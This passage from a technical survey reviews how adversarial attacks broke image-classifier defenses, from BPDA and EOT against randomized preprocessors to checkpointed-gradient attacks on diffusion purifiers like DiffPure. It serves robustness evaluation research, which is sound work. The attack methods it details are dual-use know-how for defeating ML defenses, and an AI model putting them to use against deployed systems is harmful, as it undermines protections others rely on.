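Unlike rounding, pruning can be differentiated through, so here BPDA replaced an available gradient with a more useful one. Dhillon and Carlini don't say exactly why averaging fell short, possibly because the survival probabilities depend on the image and averaging the gradients ignores how the image changes them. Ten averaged gradients were enough only against the weakened version. Gao and colleagues later broke SAP with a single random copy, but that may also have been enough only against the weakened version, since they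 reran the 2018 group's published code.

Dhillon and Carlini also warn that BPDA often makes attacks weaker because its gradient is incorrect. They found the mistake only because both groups had released their code.

### Random resizing and padding

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proposed randomly resizing and padding images, with 12,528 possible patterns of size and position. They called an attack on all of them "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would converge. Their strongest test attacked only 21 fixed patterns, with five positions at each of four sizes and one at the largest size, which leaves no room for padding.

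On one standard network, a strong iterative attack overfitted to those 21 patterns, reducing accuracy to 0.6% on them but only to 62.9% on new random ones. A single-step attack reduced accuracy on the new patterns to 32.8%. Part of that difference probably arises because the iterative attack is designed to find the smallest successful change, which leaves an image close to the decision boundary, where a small shift can restore the correct label. Still, the 30-point gap was a reason to look for a better iterative attack.

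Drawing new patterns at every step was enough for Athalye and colleagues to reduce accuracy to 0%. A perturbation that works on a few hundred patterns usually works on the rest, because the network receives nearly the same picture with each one.

The defense, combined with an adversarially trained network, had come second out of 107 in a 2017 competition. The organizers ran every entry against the same 156 attacks, so the results are weak evidence of how an entry would hold up against an attack designed for it.

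### Defenses built on generative models

PixelDefend assumes that adversarial examples are improbable images, so it uses a generative model to search for a more probable image close to the input. Its designers dismissed an attack on the whole system because the gradient would vanish on its way back through the long search and would take too long to compute. Athalye and colleagues avoided both problems with BPDA, and accuracy fell from 46% to 9%. PixelDefend did not make an adversarially trained network more robust.

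Defense-GAN has a similar design. Its generator $G$ turns a list of numbers $z$ into an image of a handwritten digit. Given an input $x$, the defense searches for the $z$ that makes $G(z)$ as close as possible to $x$, then classifies $G(z)$. The search takes many steps of gradient descent from several random starting points. When the designers attacked the defense by differentiating through all those steps, with no limit on the perturbation, they fooled the weakest version on 30% of images and the strongest on under 5%. An unlimited attack should always succeed, so these results showed the gradient was broken.

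This is the case that reparameterization was made for. The attacker looks for an adversarial example among the generator's own images, which a perfect search would leave unchanged, by solving

$$\min_z\ \|G(z)-x\|^2+c\,\ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is small when the classifier is wrong and $c$ sets the balance between fooling it and staying close to $x$. The attack starts from the $z$ whose image is nearest to $x$. Athalye and colleagues ran 50,000 steps, which took less than a minute per image, and always found an adversarial example. The average change was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier. A perfect Defense-GAN would thus have pushed adversarial examples somewhat farther away, but they would still have been close.

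The real defense resisted these images because its search is imprecise. Suppose the generator produces only two-pixel images of the form $(z,z)$, and the classifier is correct when the pixels sum to more than 1. The original image is (0.50, 0.54). The attacker finds (0.49, 0.49), which sums to 0.98. A perfect search returns it unchanged, and the classifier gets it wrong. A search that stops slightly early, at (0.51, 0.51), happens to return an image that the classifier gets right.

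Athalye and colleagues then attacked the actual search with BPDA and reduced accuracy to 55%, so they count Defense-GAN as only partly broken. It is unclear whether the remaining accuracy reflects a weak attack or protection from the search's errors, which a more accurate version of the same defense would lose. Reparameterization broke only an idealized version of Defense-GAN and did not break any of the nine defenses as their designers had built them.

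### The detector and the two defenses that held

A different kind of attack broke the LID detector, which estimates local intrinsic dimensionality from the distances between an image's internal representation and those of its nearest neighbors. The estimate is high when these distances are nearly equal. The detector's designers had observed high values for adversarial examples, so they tried to evade the detector by adding a penalty for high LID to the attack's loss. This never worked, because the gradient accounts only for the current neighbors, which change as the image changes.

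Athalye and colleagues ignored the LID detector and attacked the classifier alone until it was highly confident in the wrong class. The attack used neither BPDA nor EOT. The detector accepted 97% of the resulting images as normal, compared with 98% of unmodified images. At a budget of 0.015, accuracy fell to 2%. (The paper's summary gives 5% at 0.031, although a larger budget should never leave higher accuracy.) LID's designers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defense.

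Two papers used adversarial training, and both held up. The standard version chooses the weights $\theta$ to minimize the loss on the worst image within the budget,

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right],$$

and uses PGD to approximate the inner maximum. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its reported accuracy, and the original evaluation had already checked for all five signs of masked gradients. They did note that the method was difficult to use on ImageNet and gives limited protection against changes measured in other norms.

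Cascade adversarial training saves computation by reusing adversarial examples from an earlier network. Its paper claimed only 16% accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.015, where standard adversarial training keeps over 70%. The claim held up because the defense's designers had already run a strong attack and reported the poor result.

### Thirteen more defenses in 2020

Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no defense papers included an adaptive attack in 2017 and about a third did in 2018. Nearly all of the thirteen defenses they broke in 2020 had been tested with one. Some of those tests used BPDA or EOT but applied them incompletely. The stronger attacks that broke these defenses needed only existing tools.

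The results below are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

| Defense | Original attack | Stronger attack | What the original attack lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 13.1% | 0% | Slopes measured across the jumps |
| The same, adversarially trained | 50.0% | 0.16% | Slopes measured across the jumps |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% | Averaging over random masks |
| The same, adversarially trained | 50% | 32% | Averaging over random masks |
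| Mixup Inference | About 57% | 43.9% | Averaging at every step |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Numerically stable outputs |

#### k-winners-take-all

In the tested version of k-winners-take-all, each layer keeps only a tenth of its activations. A tiny change to the image alters which ones it keeps, and the output jumps. The designers intended these jumps to make the gradient useless. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss near a test image, they saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1%.

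The original evaluation ran gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps and tried transferring examples from a separately trained copy of the network. It described this transfer attack as the strongest black-box attack, but transferred examples often fail because two networks with the same architecture can differ a lot internally. The evaluation left out attacks that query the defended network itself and use only its outputs.

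Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss swung up and down without improving, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then estimated the loss gradient from 20,000 random points, placed in pairs on opposite sides of the image. The typical distance per pixel was equal to the whole perturbation budget. After 100 steps with these estimates, accuracy was 0% without adversarial training and 0.16% with it.

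The text describes this as a black-box attack that compares losses, but the printed formula averages ordinary gradients. The two methods can give different results when the function has jumps. Averaging ordinary gradients misses the jumps because each gradient describes only the flat stretch around its point, while the difference in loss between two distant points includes every jump between them.

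#### ME-Net

ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image by treating it as a matrix with missing entries. It resembles total variance minimization, which Athalye and colleagues had already broken. Its designers tested it with BPDA, treating the preprocessor as the identity on the backward pass, and restarted the attack several times. But they used only one random mask at each step, and restarts do not reduce the noise in each gradient.

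They also tried two adaptive attacks of their own. One computed a perturbation for the reconstructed image and added it to the original. The other restricted the gradient to broad patterns across the image. Both did worse than plain BPDA.

When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 masks, accuracy dropped from 35% to 15%. To find out why it didn't fall further, they checked whether the preprocessor resembled the identity. With one of ME-Net's reconstruction methods it didn't, because the reconstruction hardly changed the masked image and left most of the missing pixels missing. But differentiating exactly through the mask, and using the identity only for the reconstruction, made the attack slightly weaker.

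Tramèr and colleagues removed the preprocessor and still could not reduce the network's accuracy below 10%, although an ordinary network would fall to about 0%. Training on masked images had apparently made the network itself a little more robust. The preprocessor, the intended defense, added at most a few percentage points of accuracy at test time.

#### Averaging in the wrong place or with the wrong goal

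Mixup Inference makes 15 blends of 60% input and 40% another image, and averages the network's scores over them. Its designers ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations. If each run fails, their average is unlikely to do better. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the attack and drew new images at every step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the defense. They remark that they didn't need EOT, but their attack already averaged over the defense's own 15 random blends.

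Another defense, called *The Odds are Odd*, adds noise to an image and rejects it if the scores change too much. Its designers tested it using EOT, but only to make images keep the wrong label when noise was added. The averaging worked as intended, but the objective was wrong because it produced images with unusually high confidence, and the defense detected 71.4% of them. Tramèr and colleagues instead made each image's scores match those of an ordinary image from another class. That reduced detection to 17% for the version with one kind of noise and 10% for the version with ten. Averaging this new objective over the noise reduced detection to 0%.

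#### Faults without any difficult step

The defense based on error-correcting codes lost its gradient by accident. It combines many networks, each of which learns to separate one group of classes from the others. The implementation squeezed their outputs into the range from 0 to 1 and then took two logarithms, which lost numerical precision. At a budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn any image gray, so accuracy should have fallen to 0%, but it was still nearly 40%. The designers had taken the steep drop in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unstable operations, changed the loss, targeted each wrong class in turn, and reduced accuracy to below 5%.

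Some failures had nothing to do with obfuscated gradients. One ensemble's original evaluation used an attack with only 10 steps, which left 48% accuracy at a budget of 0.01. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10%.

BPDA also has limits. The detector in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* counts how many steps an attack needs to change an image's label. Its designers tried to evade it with a four-term loss, using BPDA on two of the terms, but failed. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that BPDA works only when a function is already almost differentiable. Their simpler attack generated a high-confidence adversarial example, then used binary search between it and the original image to find a point that passed both of the detector's tests. This reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 without triggering the detector.

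### Why so many defenses fell

A classifier's decision boundary separates the images it assigns to one class from those it assigns to others. To make a classifier more robust, a defense has to move that boundary farther from the test images. Most of the broken defenses moved it very little and mainly made the direction toward it harder to compute.

The identity is a good surrogate for a preprocessor $g$ when $g(x)$ is close to $x$, but that closeness also limits how much $g$ protects the classifier $f$. If it holds for clean and perturbed images alike, $f(g(x))$ and $f(x)$ will usually agree, and many perturbations that fool $f$ will also fool the whole system. A preprocessor could avoid this by removing only the perturbation, but it would have to distinguish the perturbation from the rest of the image, and an attacker who includes the preprocessor in the attack can look for perturbations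 that it keeps.

The measurements mostly fit this explanation. Thermometer encoding was no more robust than an undefended network. Attacks that ignored SAP's pruning worked better than attacks that differentiated through it. PixelDefend gave no extra protection to an adversarially trained network, and Mixup Inference added about one point to the underlying network's accuracy under attack. Defense-GAN and ME-Net are partial exceptions, since both seem to have moved the decision boundary a little.

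Adversarial training changes the weights and therefore the decision boundary, and it was the only approach among the nine whose claims survived. However, it needs a strong attack during training. In three cases, adding a defense that masks gradients made adversarial training worse. Accuracy under attack was 30% with thermometer encoding and 47% without it, 32% with ME-Net and over 40% without it, and almost zero with k-winners-take-all. The masked gradient produces weak adversarial examples during training, and the network learns to resist only those.

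### The trade-off between robustness and invariance

Gao and colleagues give a more formal explanation for random preprocessors. A network is invariant to a defense's randomness if it gives the same label for every random draw. They argue that a preprocessor gains apparent robustness by making the network less invariant, and loses that robustness when the designer restores accuracy.

Their theorem uses a problem where the input is a single number and the two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, are equally common. An input from class $y$ follows a normal distribution with mean $y$ and variance 1. The best classifier predicts $+1$ for positive inputs and $-1$ for negative ones. The attacker can shift the input by up to $\varepsilon$.

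An input from the positive class is correct before the attack if it is above 0, and still correct after the attack if it was above $\varepsilon$. The negative class mirrors this. Among inputs that the classifier gets right, the share that remains right is therefore

$$\frac{\Phi(1-\varepsilon)}{\Phi(1)},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\varepsilon=0.5$ this is 0.69/0.84, or 0.82.

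Now add a defense that shifts each input by a random amount with mean 1 and variance 1. The shifted input has variance 2, and its mean is 2 for the positive class and 0 for the negative. The classifier still splits at 0, which is now the wrong place. With $\Phi'(u)=\Phi(u/\sqrt2)$, the share that remains right is

$$\frac{\Phi'(-\varepsilon)+\Phi'(2-\varepsilon)}{\Phi'(0)+\Phi'(2)}\approx 0.86.$$

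Robustness seems to have improved, but the defense now misclassifies half of the negative class before any attack, so the designer retrains the classifier on shifted inputs. This moves the split to 1 and changes the share to $\Phi'(1-\varepsilon)/\Phi'(1)$, or 0.84. The designer then takes a majority vote over many random shifts. The noise cancels out, so every input gets the label it had without the defense, and the share returns to 0.82.

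Gao and colleagues divide by the number of inputs that were right before the attack. Dividing by all inputs gives a different picture:

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy, all inputs | Robust accuracy, correct inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84% | 69% | 0.82 |
| Random shift | 71% | 61% | 0.86 |
| Random shift, retrained | 76% | 64% | 0.84 |
| Majority vote | 84% | 69% | 0.82 |

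The random shift reduced the number of inputs that the model still classified correctly under attack. The ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy rose only because clean accuracy fell by a larger proportion. This happened because most of the inputs that the shift caused the model to misclassify were near the decision boundary, where the attack would have succeeded anyway. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the apparent robustness of these defenses to errors that the randomness introduces.

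According to the theorem, the robustness the defense provides in this setting strictly decreases as retraining and voting make the classifier more invariant. The theorem doesn't cover real networks, so Gao and colleagues also ran experiments on Imagenette. They applied up to six of BaRT's random transforms and measured attack success before and after fine-tuning the network on transformed images. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90% and the attacks' success rate to nearly 100%. When they used strong Gaussian noise instead of the transforms, targeted attacks almost always failed before fine-tuning and succeeded much more often afterward.

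These experiments make a good case against judging a random defense before its network has adapted to it. They don't show that every kind of randomness is useless, and Gao and colleagues don't claim that.

### When randomness can help

In 2020, Pinot and colleagues made a theoretical case for randomization by treating attack and defense as a game. They showed that, under mild conditions on the data, for any deterministic classifier there is a random mixture of classifiers that does better.

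For example, suppose two networks both classify an image correctly, and each has an adversarial example within the budget, but no perturbation within the budget fools both. An attacker can always beat a defender who uses only one of them. If the defender instead tosses a coin to choose the network for each prediction, no perturbation succeeds more than half the time. EOT would give the attacker a correct gradient but couldn't raise that limit.

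Random resizing lacks this property because one perturbation can fool nearly all of its patterns. SAP's designers had also appealed to game theory, but its random draws all resemble the original network, and perturbations made for that network fool most of them. Gao and colleagues suggest splitting a task into independent parts, such as different frequency bands in speech recognition, so that an attack on one part doesn't carry over to the others. The benefit still shrinks if the attacker can make repeated attempts.

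Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, uses its noise to make a proof possible. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class gets a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies. If an attacker moves the image by a distance $d$, measured as ordinary straight-line distance (the $\ell_2$ norm), the cloud of noisy copies moves by $d$ too. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the share can fall. In the worst case, the boundary is flat and lies directly across the attacker's path, and the new share is

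$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

The class keeps its majority as long as $d$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, this bound is 1.16. The defender has to estimate $p$ from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty. It holds however the attacker finds the perturbation, so a better gradient cannot weaken it.

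The guaranteed distance is small compared with the changes made by the attacks above. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a total distance of 1.16 spread evenly over them changes each by about 0.003, less than one of the 255 steps between black and white. Changing every value by 8/255 moves the image a distance of about 12. Gao and colleagues' attacks, which fooled smoothed classifiers at that budget, therefore don't contradict the proof.

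## Attacking purification by diffusion models

Like randomized smoothing, diffusion purification adds noise to an image, but it then uses a generative model to remove the noise before classification. In 2022 Weili Nie and colleagues introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, and reported about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Later attacks reduced this to 42–48% when a single run decides the label, and to below 20% when one misclassification in many runs counts as a successful attack. Unless stated otherwise, all results below use CIFAR-10 and the same budget.

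### How the purifiers work

DiffPure first mixes the image $x$ with Gaussian noise $\xi$:

$$x_T=\sqrt{a}\,x+\sqrt{1-a}\,\xi.$$

It then removes the noise in $T$ small steps. At each step, a neural network estimates the noise, and the purifier subtracts part of that estimate and adds a little fresh noise. On CIFAR-10, $T$ is 100 and $a$ is about 0.90 under the standard noise schedule, so the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.16 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, five times the attacker's budget. Defenders hope that the noise masks the perturbation and that the diffusion model, trained on clean images, restores a clean one. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN used the same idea with older generative models.

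GDMP, a guided version, purifies the image four times in a row with 36 steps each. At every step it also pulls the image back toward the original input, so that purification does not erase the content. Energy-based purifiers use a network $U$ that gives natural-looking images low values, and repeat the update

$$x^{k+1}=x^k-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x^k)+\eta z_k,$$

where $z_k$ is fresh noise. The defense of Hill and colleagues does this 1,500 times.

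Each of these steps is differentiable, so an attacker could in principle use the exact gradient and average it over random copies. The obstacle is memory, because ordinary backpropagation keeps all the intermediate values of every network call until the backward pass, and a purifier makes 100 or more calls per image. For years, evaluators instead used gradients that took less memory to compute.

### The adjoint method and the shortened run

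BPDA with the identity requires the least computation because it skips the purifier on the backward pass. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process described by a differential equation. It stores only the final image, then solves a second equation backward in time to recover the intermediate images and the gradient together. The result is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.

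In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) replaced the adjoint method with direct backpropagation through a shortened denoising run. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in a few large steps or many small ones, so the attacker can, for example, use 10 steps instead of 100. The attack succeeds only if the resulting image also fools the full-length defense.

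| Accuracy under attack (%) | Identity | Adjoint | Shortened run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45 | 74.38 | 46.84 |
| GDMP | 75.59 | – | 24.06 |

The adjoint method also overstated the robustness of SODEF, a defense small enough for exact gradients to be computed by ordinary backpropagation. Under attack, the classifier without SODEF kept 53.69% accuracy. Adding SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but exact gradients showed that it lowered accuracy to 49.28%.

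Du and colleagues later re-evaluated both methods on DiffPure, averaging the classifier's scores over 50 runs. The adjoint attack lowered accuracy only from 93.33% to 91.67% on a small set of images. The shortened-run attack left accuracy at 50.59% on a larger set.

### Gradient checkpointing

An attacker can also compute the exact gradient without storing all the intermediate values. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, brought this technique, known as gradient checkpointing, to diffusion purification. The forward pass saves only the image and the noise at each step. The backward pass then recomputes one step at a time:

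```
x[T] = sqrt(a) * x_adv + sqrt(1 - a) * noise
for t = T, ..., 1, with gradient tracking off:
    draw z[t]; save x[t] and z[t]
    x[t-1] = step(x[t], z[t], t)

g = gradient of L(classifier(x[0]), y) at x[0]
for t = 1, ..., T, with gradient tracking on:
    out = step(x[t], z[t], t)             # repeat one saved step
    g = gradient of sum(out * detach(g)) at x[t]
    discard everything computed for this step
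return sqrt(a) * g
```

In the second loop, `g` starts each pass as the gradient at the step's output. The code multiplies the output by `g`, sums the result and differentiates the sum with respect to the step's input. This gives $J^{\top}g$, where $J$ is the step's Jacobian. By the chain rule, this product is the gradient at the step's input, and it becomes the new `g`. The last line accounts for the initial mixing with noise.

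The attacker holds the intermediate values of only one step at a time. The saved images and noise take about 2.5 megabytes for a CIFAR-10 image and 100 steps. The attack takes longer because every step runs twice. In a test on an energy-based purifier, Du and colleagues found that checkpointing doubled the running time, while ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150 steps. Against DiffPure, their exact attack took 18 minutes per image, the adjoint method took 23 and the shortened run took 4.

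Kang and colleagues combined checkpointing with an additional loss. They worried that the gradient would vanish over so many layers, so the loss rewarded the attack for making the half-denoised image at each noise level differ from the noised image at the same level. They reported that DiffPure's accuracy fell from 70.64% to 46.88%. But Du and colleagues and Kassis and colleagues both point out that this attack still used the adjoint method on DiffPure itself, and used checkpointing only on purifiers with discrete steps.

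The extra loss proved unnecessary. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) attacked DiffPure with plain PGD, using checkpointed gradients, 200 steps and 20 random copies, and measured a robust accuracy of 45.83%. Doubling the copies or the steps barely changed the result (45.64% and 46.16%, respectively), so this attack had leveled off. Kassis and colleagues ran attacks with and without the extra loss, using exact gradients for both, and DiffPure's accuracy under a majority vote was 39.45% in both cases. On an ImageNet classifier, the extra loss weakened the attack, and accuracy was 42.21% with it and 32.81% without it.

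### When random runs pull in different directions

In *DiffHammer* (2024), Wang, Fu and colleagues argued that averaging gradients over runs can fail against a purifier this random. Suppose half of the runs give a wrong label if the attacker brightens a pixel, and the other half if the attacker darkens it. The gradients from the two halves cancel, so an averaged attack leaves the pixel unchanged and fools none of the runs. An attacker who ignores the second half and brightens the pixel fools half the runs, and has a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten tries.

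The attack estimates which runs of the purifier share a weakness and gives those runs more weight in the average. It computes the classifier's gradient for every purified copy but backpropagates the weighted sum through only one representative run of the purifier. This shortcut reduced attack strength on DiffPure by about 3.5 percentage points and avoided roughly a tenfold increase in running time.

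| DiffPure accuracy (%) | No attack | Identity | PGD | Weighted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over ten runs | 90.98 | 70.74 | 52.73 | 42.54 |
| Correct on all ten runs | 76.56 | 36.72 | 31.05 | 22.66 |

After the attack, 46.3% of the images received a mixture of right and wrong labels over ten runs. This shows that runs differ in which images fool them, but the comparison with PGD is less certain because Kassis and colleagues found an error in the gradient code behind these results. When they reran both attacks with their own gradients, DiffPure still classified 38.28% of images correctly by majority vote under the weighted attack and 39.45% under the standard attack, a difference of three images. On GDMP the weighted attack was clearly worse, leaving 25.39% correctly classified against 16.80% for the standard attack.

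The weighted attack did better on DiffPure when a single error counted as success, leaving 10.16% of images correctly classified instead of 17.19%. Kassis and colleagues attribute this to chance, but the gap is 18 images out of 256 and favors the attack designed to concentrate on the weakest runs. On GDMP the two attacks were about equal under this rule, so there is still little evidence that weighting helps.

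### Errors in the gradient code

Checkpointing is simple to describe and easy to get wrong. Kassis and colleagues examined earlier attacks and list these faults:

- The attacks averaged too few copies. Most used 10 to 20, while the spread between repeated gradient estimates kept shrinking until about 64.
- The backward pass used slightly different times. Each denoising step depends on the current time, which the solver and the recomputation code rounded differently. Over 100 steps, the resulting error grew as large as the gradient itself.
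- The backward pass did not replay the same noise. This hardly matters for DiffPure, where the noise is simply added and drops out of the derivative. It matters when a purifier's guidance is itself random.
- The code ignored guidance. GDMP compares each intermediate image with the input, so the input affects the result at every step, but earlier code followed only the main path. The guidance is itself a gradient, so following the other paths takes second derivatives, which standard software does not keep by default.
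- The code for the weighted attack mixed two step sizes. It ran the purifier with small steps and then applied derivatives meant for steps twice as large.

They measured most of these errors on a single image, and a large gradient error doesn't always make an attack much weaker. According to Kassis and colleagues, no earlier attack on GDMP included the guidance paths. Lee and Kim's attack still reduced GDMP's accuracy to 24%, and the corrected gradients lowered it only to 19.53%. On DiffPure, the corrected attack left accuracy at 48.05% when scored on one run, slightly higher than the 46.84% under Lee and Kim's attack, although the corrected attack took only ten steps.

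MimicDiffusion, a much clearer case, builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so code that ignores the guidance computes no useful gradient. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues included the guidance and used 128 copies, which reduced this to 25.78% under a majority vote and to 2.73% when a single error counted as a failure.

### Steering the purifier

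Defenders had argued that a diffusion model almost always produces a natural-looking image, so an adversarial perturbation is unlikely to survive. On this view, an attacker can only try to slip something past a fixed filter. Kassis and colleagues prove a theorem against it. Let $p(u\mid x)$ be the probability density of the purified image $u$ for an input $x$, and $w(u)$ the probability that the classifier gets $u$ wrong. The chance of an error, and its gradient, are

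$$W(x)=\int w(u)\,p(u\mid x)\,du,\qquad \nabla_x W(x)=\int w(u)\,\nabla_x p(u\mid x)\,du.$$

The function $w$ does not depend on the input, so the attack can raise $W$ only by changing which images the purifier produces. If the whole system is smooth, the gradient of $W$ equals the average of the backpropagated gradients over random runs. A standard EOT attack with exact gradients therefore steers the purifier toward images that the classifier gets wrong.

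The theorem describes the attack as optimizing the diffusion model's weights, but the weights stay fixed and the attacker changes only the input. The same argument applies to any smooth random preprocessor. It shows that an attacker can influence purification, but only experiments can measure how much a perturbation of up to 8/255 can change the output.

### What the identity missed

Du and colleagues measured how much the choice of gradient matters, using 100 attack steps and 20 copies in each case. They attacked 510 images and scored each one on the average of 50 purified copies.

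| Accuracy (%) | No attack | Identity | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.33 | 86.08 | 41.76 |
| A purifier with discrete diffusion steps | 90.79 | 76.47 | 35.48 |
| Energy-based purifier, retrained | 84.51 | 49.80 | 6.08 |

Averaging over 20 copies did not correct the identity's wrong slope. An attacker who uses the identity assumes that the purifier leaves its input nearly unchanged, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* shows that diffusion purifiers do not. The largest pixel difference from the clean image was 0.031 before purification and 0.316 after it. With the noise held fixed, the purifier also shrank random perturbations to about a quarter of their size, while largely preserving changes that resemble differences between natural images. The identity gives the attacker no way to distinguish these two kinds of change, so the attacker probably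 uses much of the perturbation budget on changes that the purifier removes.

The 6% for the energy-based purifier needs a qualification. Each update contains $\nabla U$, so its table of derivatives is

$$I-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2U,$$

where $\nabla^2U$ holds the second derivatives of $U$. The original network used leaky ReLU units, whose graphs consist of two straight lines. Its second derivatives are therefore zero almost everywhere, and the exact derivative of every update is the identity. Exact gradients and BPDA then give the same attack, and the original purifier kept about 53.5%. To obtain a more informative gradient, Du and colleagues trained a new purifier with smooth units, and the 6% belongs to that one.

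The original purifier may be no more robust than the smooth one. Like rounding, its zero second derivatives hide how the updates respond to larger changes in the image. A direct test would run the original purifier on the forward pass and use the smooth network's derivatives on the backward pass, which is BPDA with a better surrogate than the identity.

### Reconciling the scores

The published figures for DiffPure range from below 20% to almost 50%, even among attacks that use exact or nearly exact gradients. Much of the spread comes from differences in what counts as a successful attack. In the table, the smaller classifier is WideResNet-28-10 and the larger is WideResNet-70-16.

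| Evaluation | Classifier | Steps × copies | The attack succeeds if the defense is | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kassis and colleagues | Smaller | 10 × 128 | Wrong on one run of the final image | 48.05% |
| Du and colleagues | Smaller | 100 × 20 | Wrong on one run of the final image | 43.53% |
| Du and colleagues | Smaller | 100 × 20 | Wrong on the average of 50 runs | 41.76% |
| Wang and colleagues | Larger | 150 × 10 | Wrong on average over ten runs | 42.54% |
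| Kassis and colleagues | Larger | 100 × 10 | Wrong by majority of ten runs | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Smaller | 20 × 10 | Wrong at least once in 20 runs of the final image | 30.86% |
| Wang and colleagues | Larger | 150 × 10 | Wrong at least once in ten runs | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Larger | 100 × 10 | Wrong at least once in ten runs, at any attack step | 17.19% |

The accuracies in the first five rows, where one lucky run is not enough to decide an image's result, lie within nine points of each other. The results of Lee and Kim (46.84%) and of Li and colleagues (45.83%) fall in the same range. With 512 images, an accuracy of 45% has a standard deviation of 2.2 points from the choice of images alone, which is enough to explain many of the differences. Du and colleagues' 42% and Kassis and colleagues' 17% measure different things.

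The 17.19% also lacks a suitable baseline, because Kassis and colleagues print it beside a clean accuracy of 89.06% that comes from a single run. In tests by Wang and colleagues, only 76.56% of unmodified images got the right label on all ten runs. The any-error rule also applied at every attack step, which allowed up to 1,000 runs, and some unmodified images would be misclassified at least once in that many runs.

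Some published results still disagree. Kassis and colleagues attribute their lower scores under the any-error rule to correct gradients, but they compare their runs with figures printed in the *DiffHammer* paper. The code, images and numbers of steps all differ, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Kassis and colleagues also report that Liu and colleagues measured 62.11% with supposedly exact gradients, and they blame faults in Liu's code without isolating one. The adjoint method left accuracy at 74.38% in Lee and Kim's test and 88.33% in Du and colleagues' test, both scored on one run. The two tests used different images, but that is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap.

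### A majority vote and a low-frequency attack

Kassis and colleagues propose that DiffPure classify several purified copies of an input and return the most common label. Increasing the number of copies from ten to 128 raised DiffPure's accuracy under their standard attack from 39.45% to 47.72%, and GDMP's from 16.80% to 32.81%. On one high-end GPU, purification took 5.3 seconds for one copy, 6.5 for ten and 26.5 for 128.

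They then broke the voting version with a different kind of perturbation, which shifts whole regions of the image. DiffPure's noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so it hides these shifts much less well than changes to single pixels. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.16 on each pixel has a standard deviation of only 0.02 when averaged over a block of 8 by 8 pixels. A shift of 0.031 across the whole block is larger than this averaged noise, although it is only about a fifth of the noise on any one pixel.

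The attack adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image and passes the result through a chain of smoothing filters $F_\theta$. Each pixel has its own filter weights, so the attack can smooth strongly where people are unlikely to notice. It minimizes

$$\ell\left(F_\theta(x+\delta)\right)+c\,\max\left(d(x,F_\theta(x+\delta))-0.05,\ 0\right),$$

where $\ell$ is small when the defended classifier is wrong and $d$ is LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. The second term is zero as long as that difference stays below 0.05. Under a vote of 128 copies, DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3%, and GDMP's to less than 1%. On ImageNet, where the vote used eight copies, neither defense kept more than 0.4%.

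This result shows that the voting defense's remaining robustness depends heavily on how the threat model measures a small change. It does not show that the defense has 3% robust accuracy at 8/255, because the attack does not limit the change to any single pixel and may use images outside that budget. Adversarial training has the same weakness. Adding DiffPure to a classifier trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks left a robust accuracy of 0.78%.

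### Where the remaining robustness comes from

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) measures how much of DiffPure's robustness comes from randomness by giving the attacker the exact noise the defense will use. Accuracy under PGD was 71.9% when the attacker did not know the noise and 23.7% when it did. The paper calls the 23.7% genuine robustness and attributes the other 48 points to gradient masking caused by randomness. It also cites a similar test by Liu and colleagues, in which accuracy fell to 16.8%.

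Masking probably accounts for much less than the full 48 points. The 71.9% comes from an attack without averaging, and averaging lowered it to 59.3%. Stronger attacks that also had no knowledge of the noise lowered it to between 42% and 48%, so at least half of the 48 points came from using a weak attack. The remaining 20 points or so may not be masking either, because randomness can give real protection while the draws stay secret, as in the earlier example of a coin toss between two networks.

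For the part that survives known noise, the paper offers a measurable cause. It defines a compression rate,

$$\frac{\|g(x+\eta)-g(x)\|}{\|\eta\|},$$

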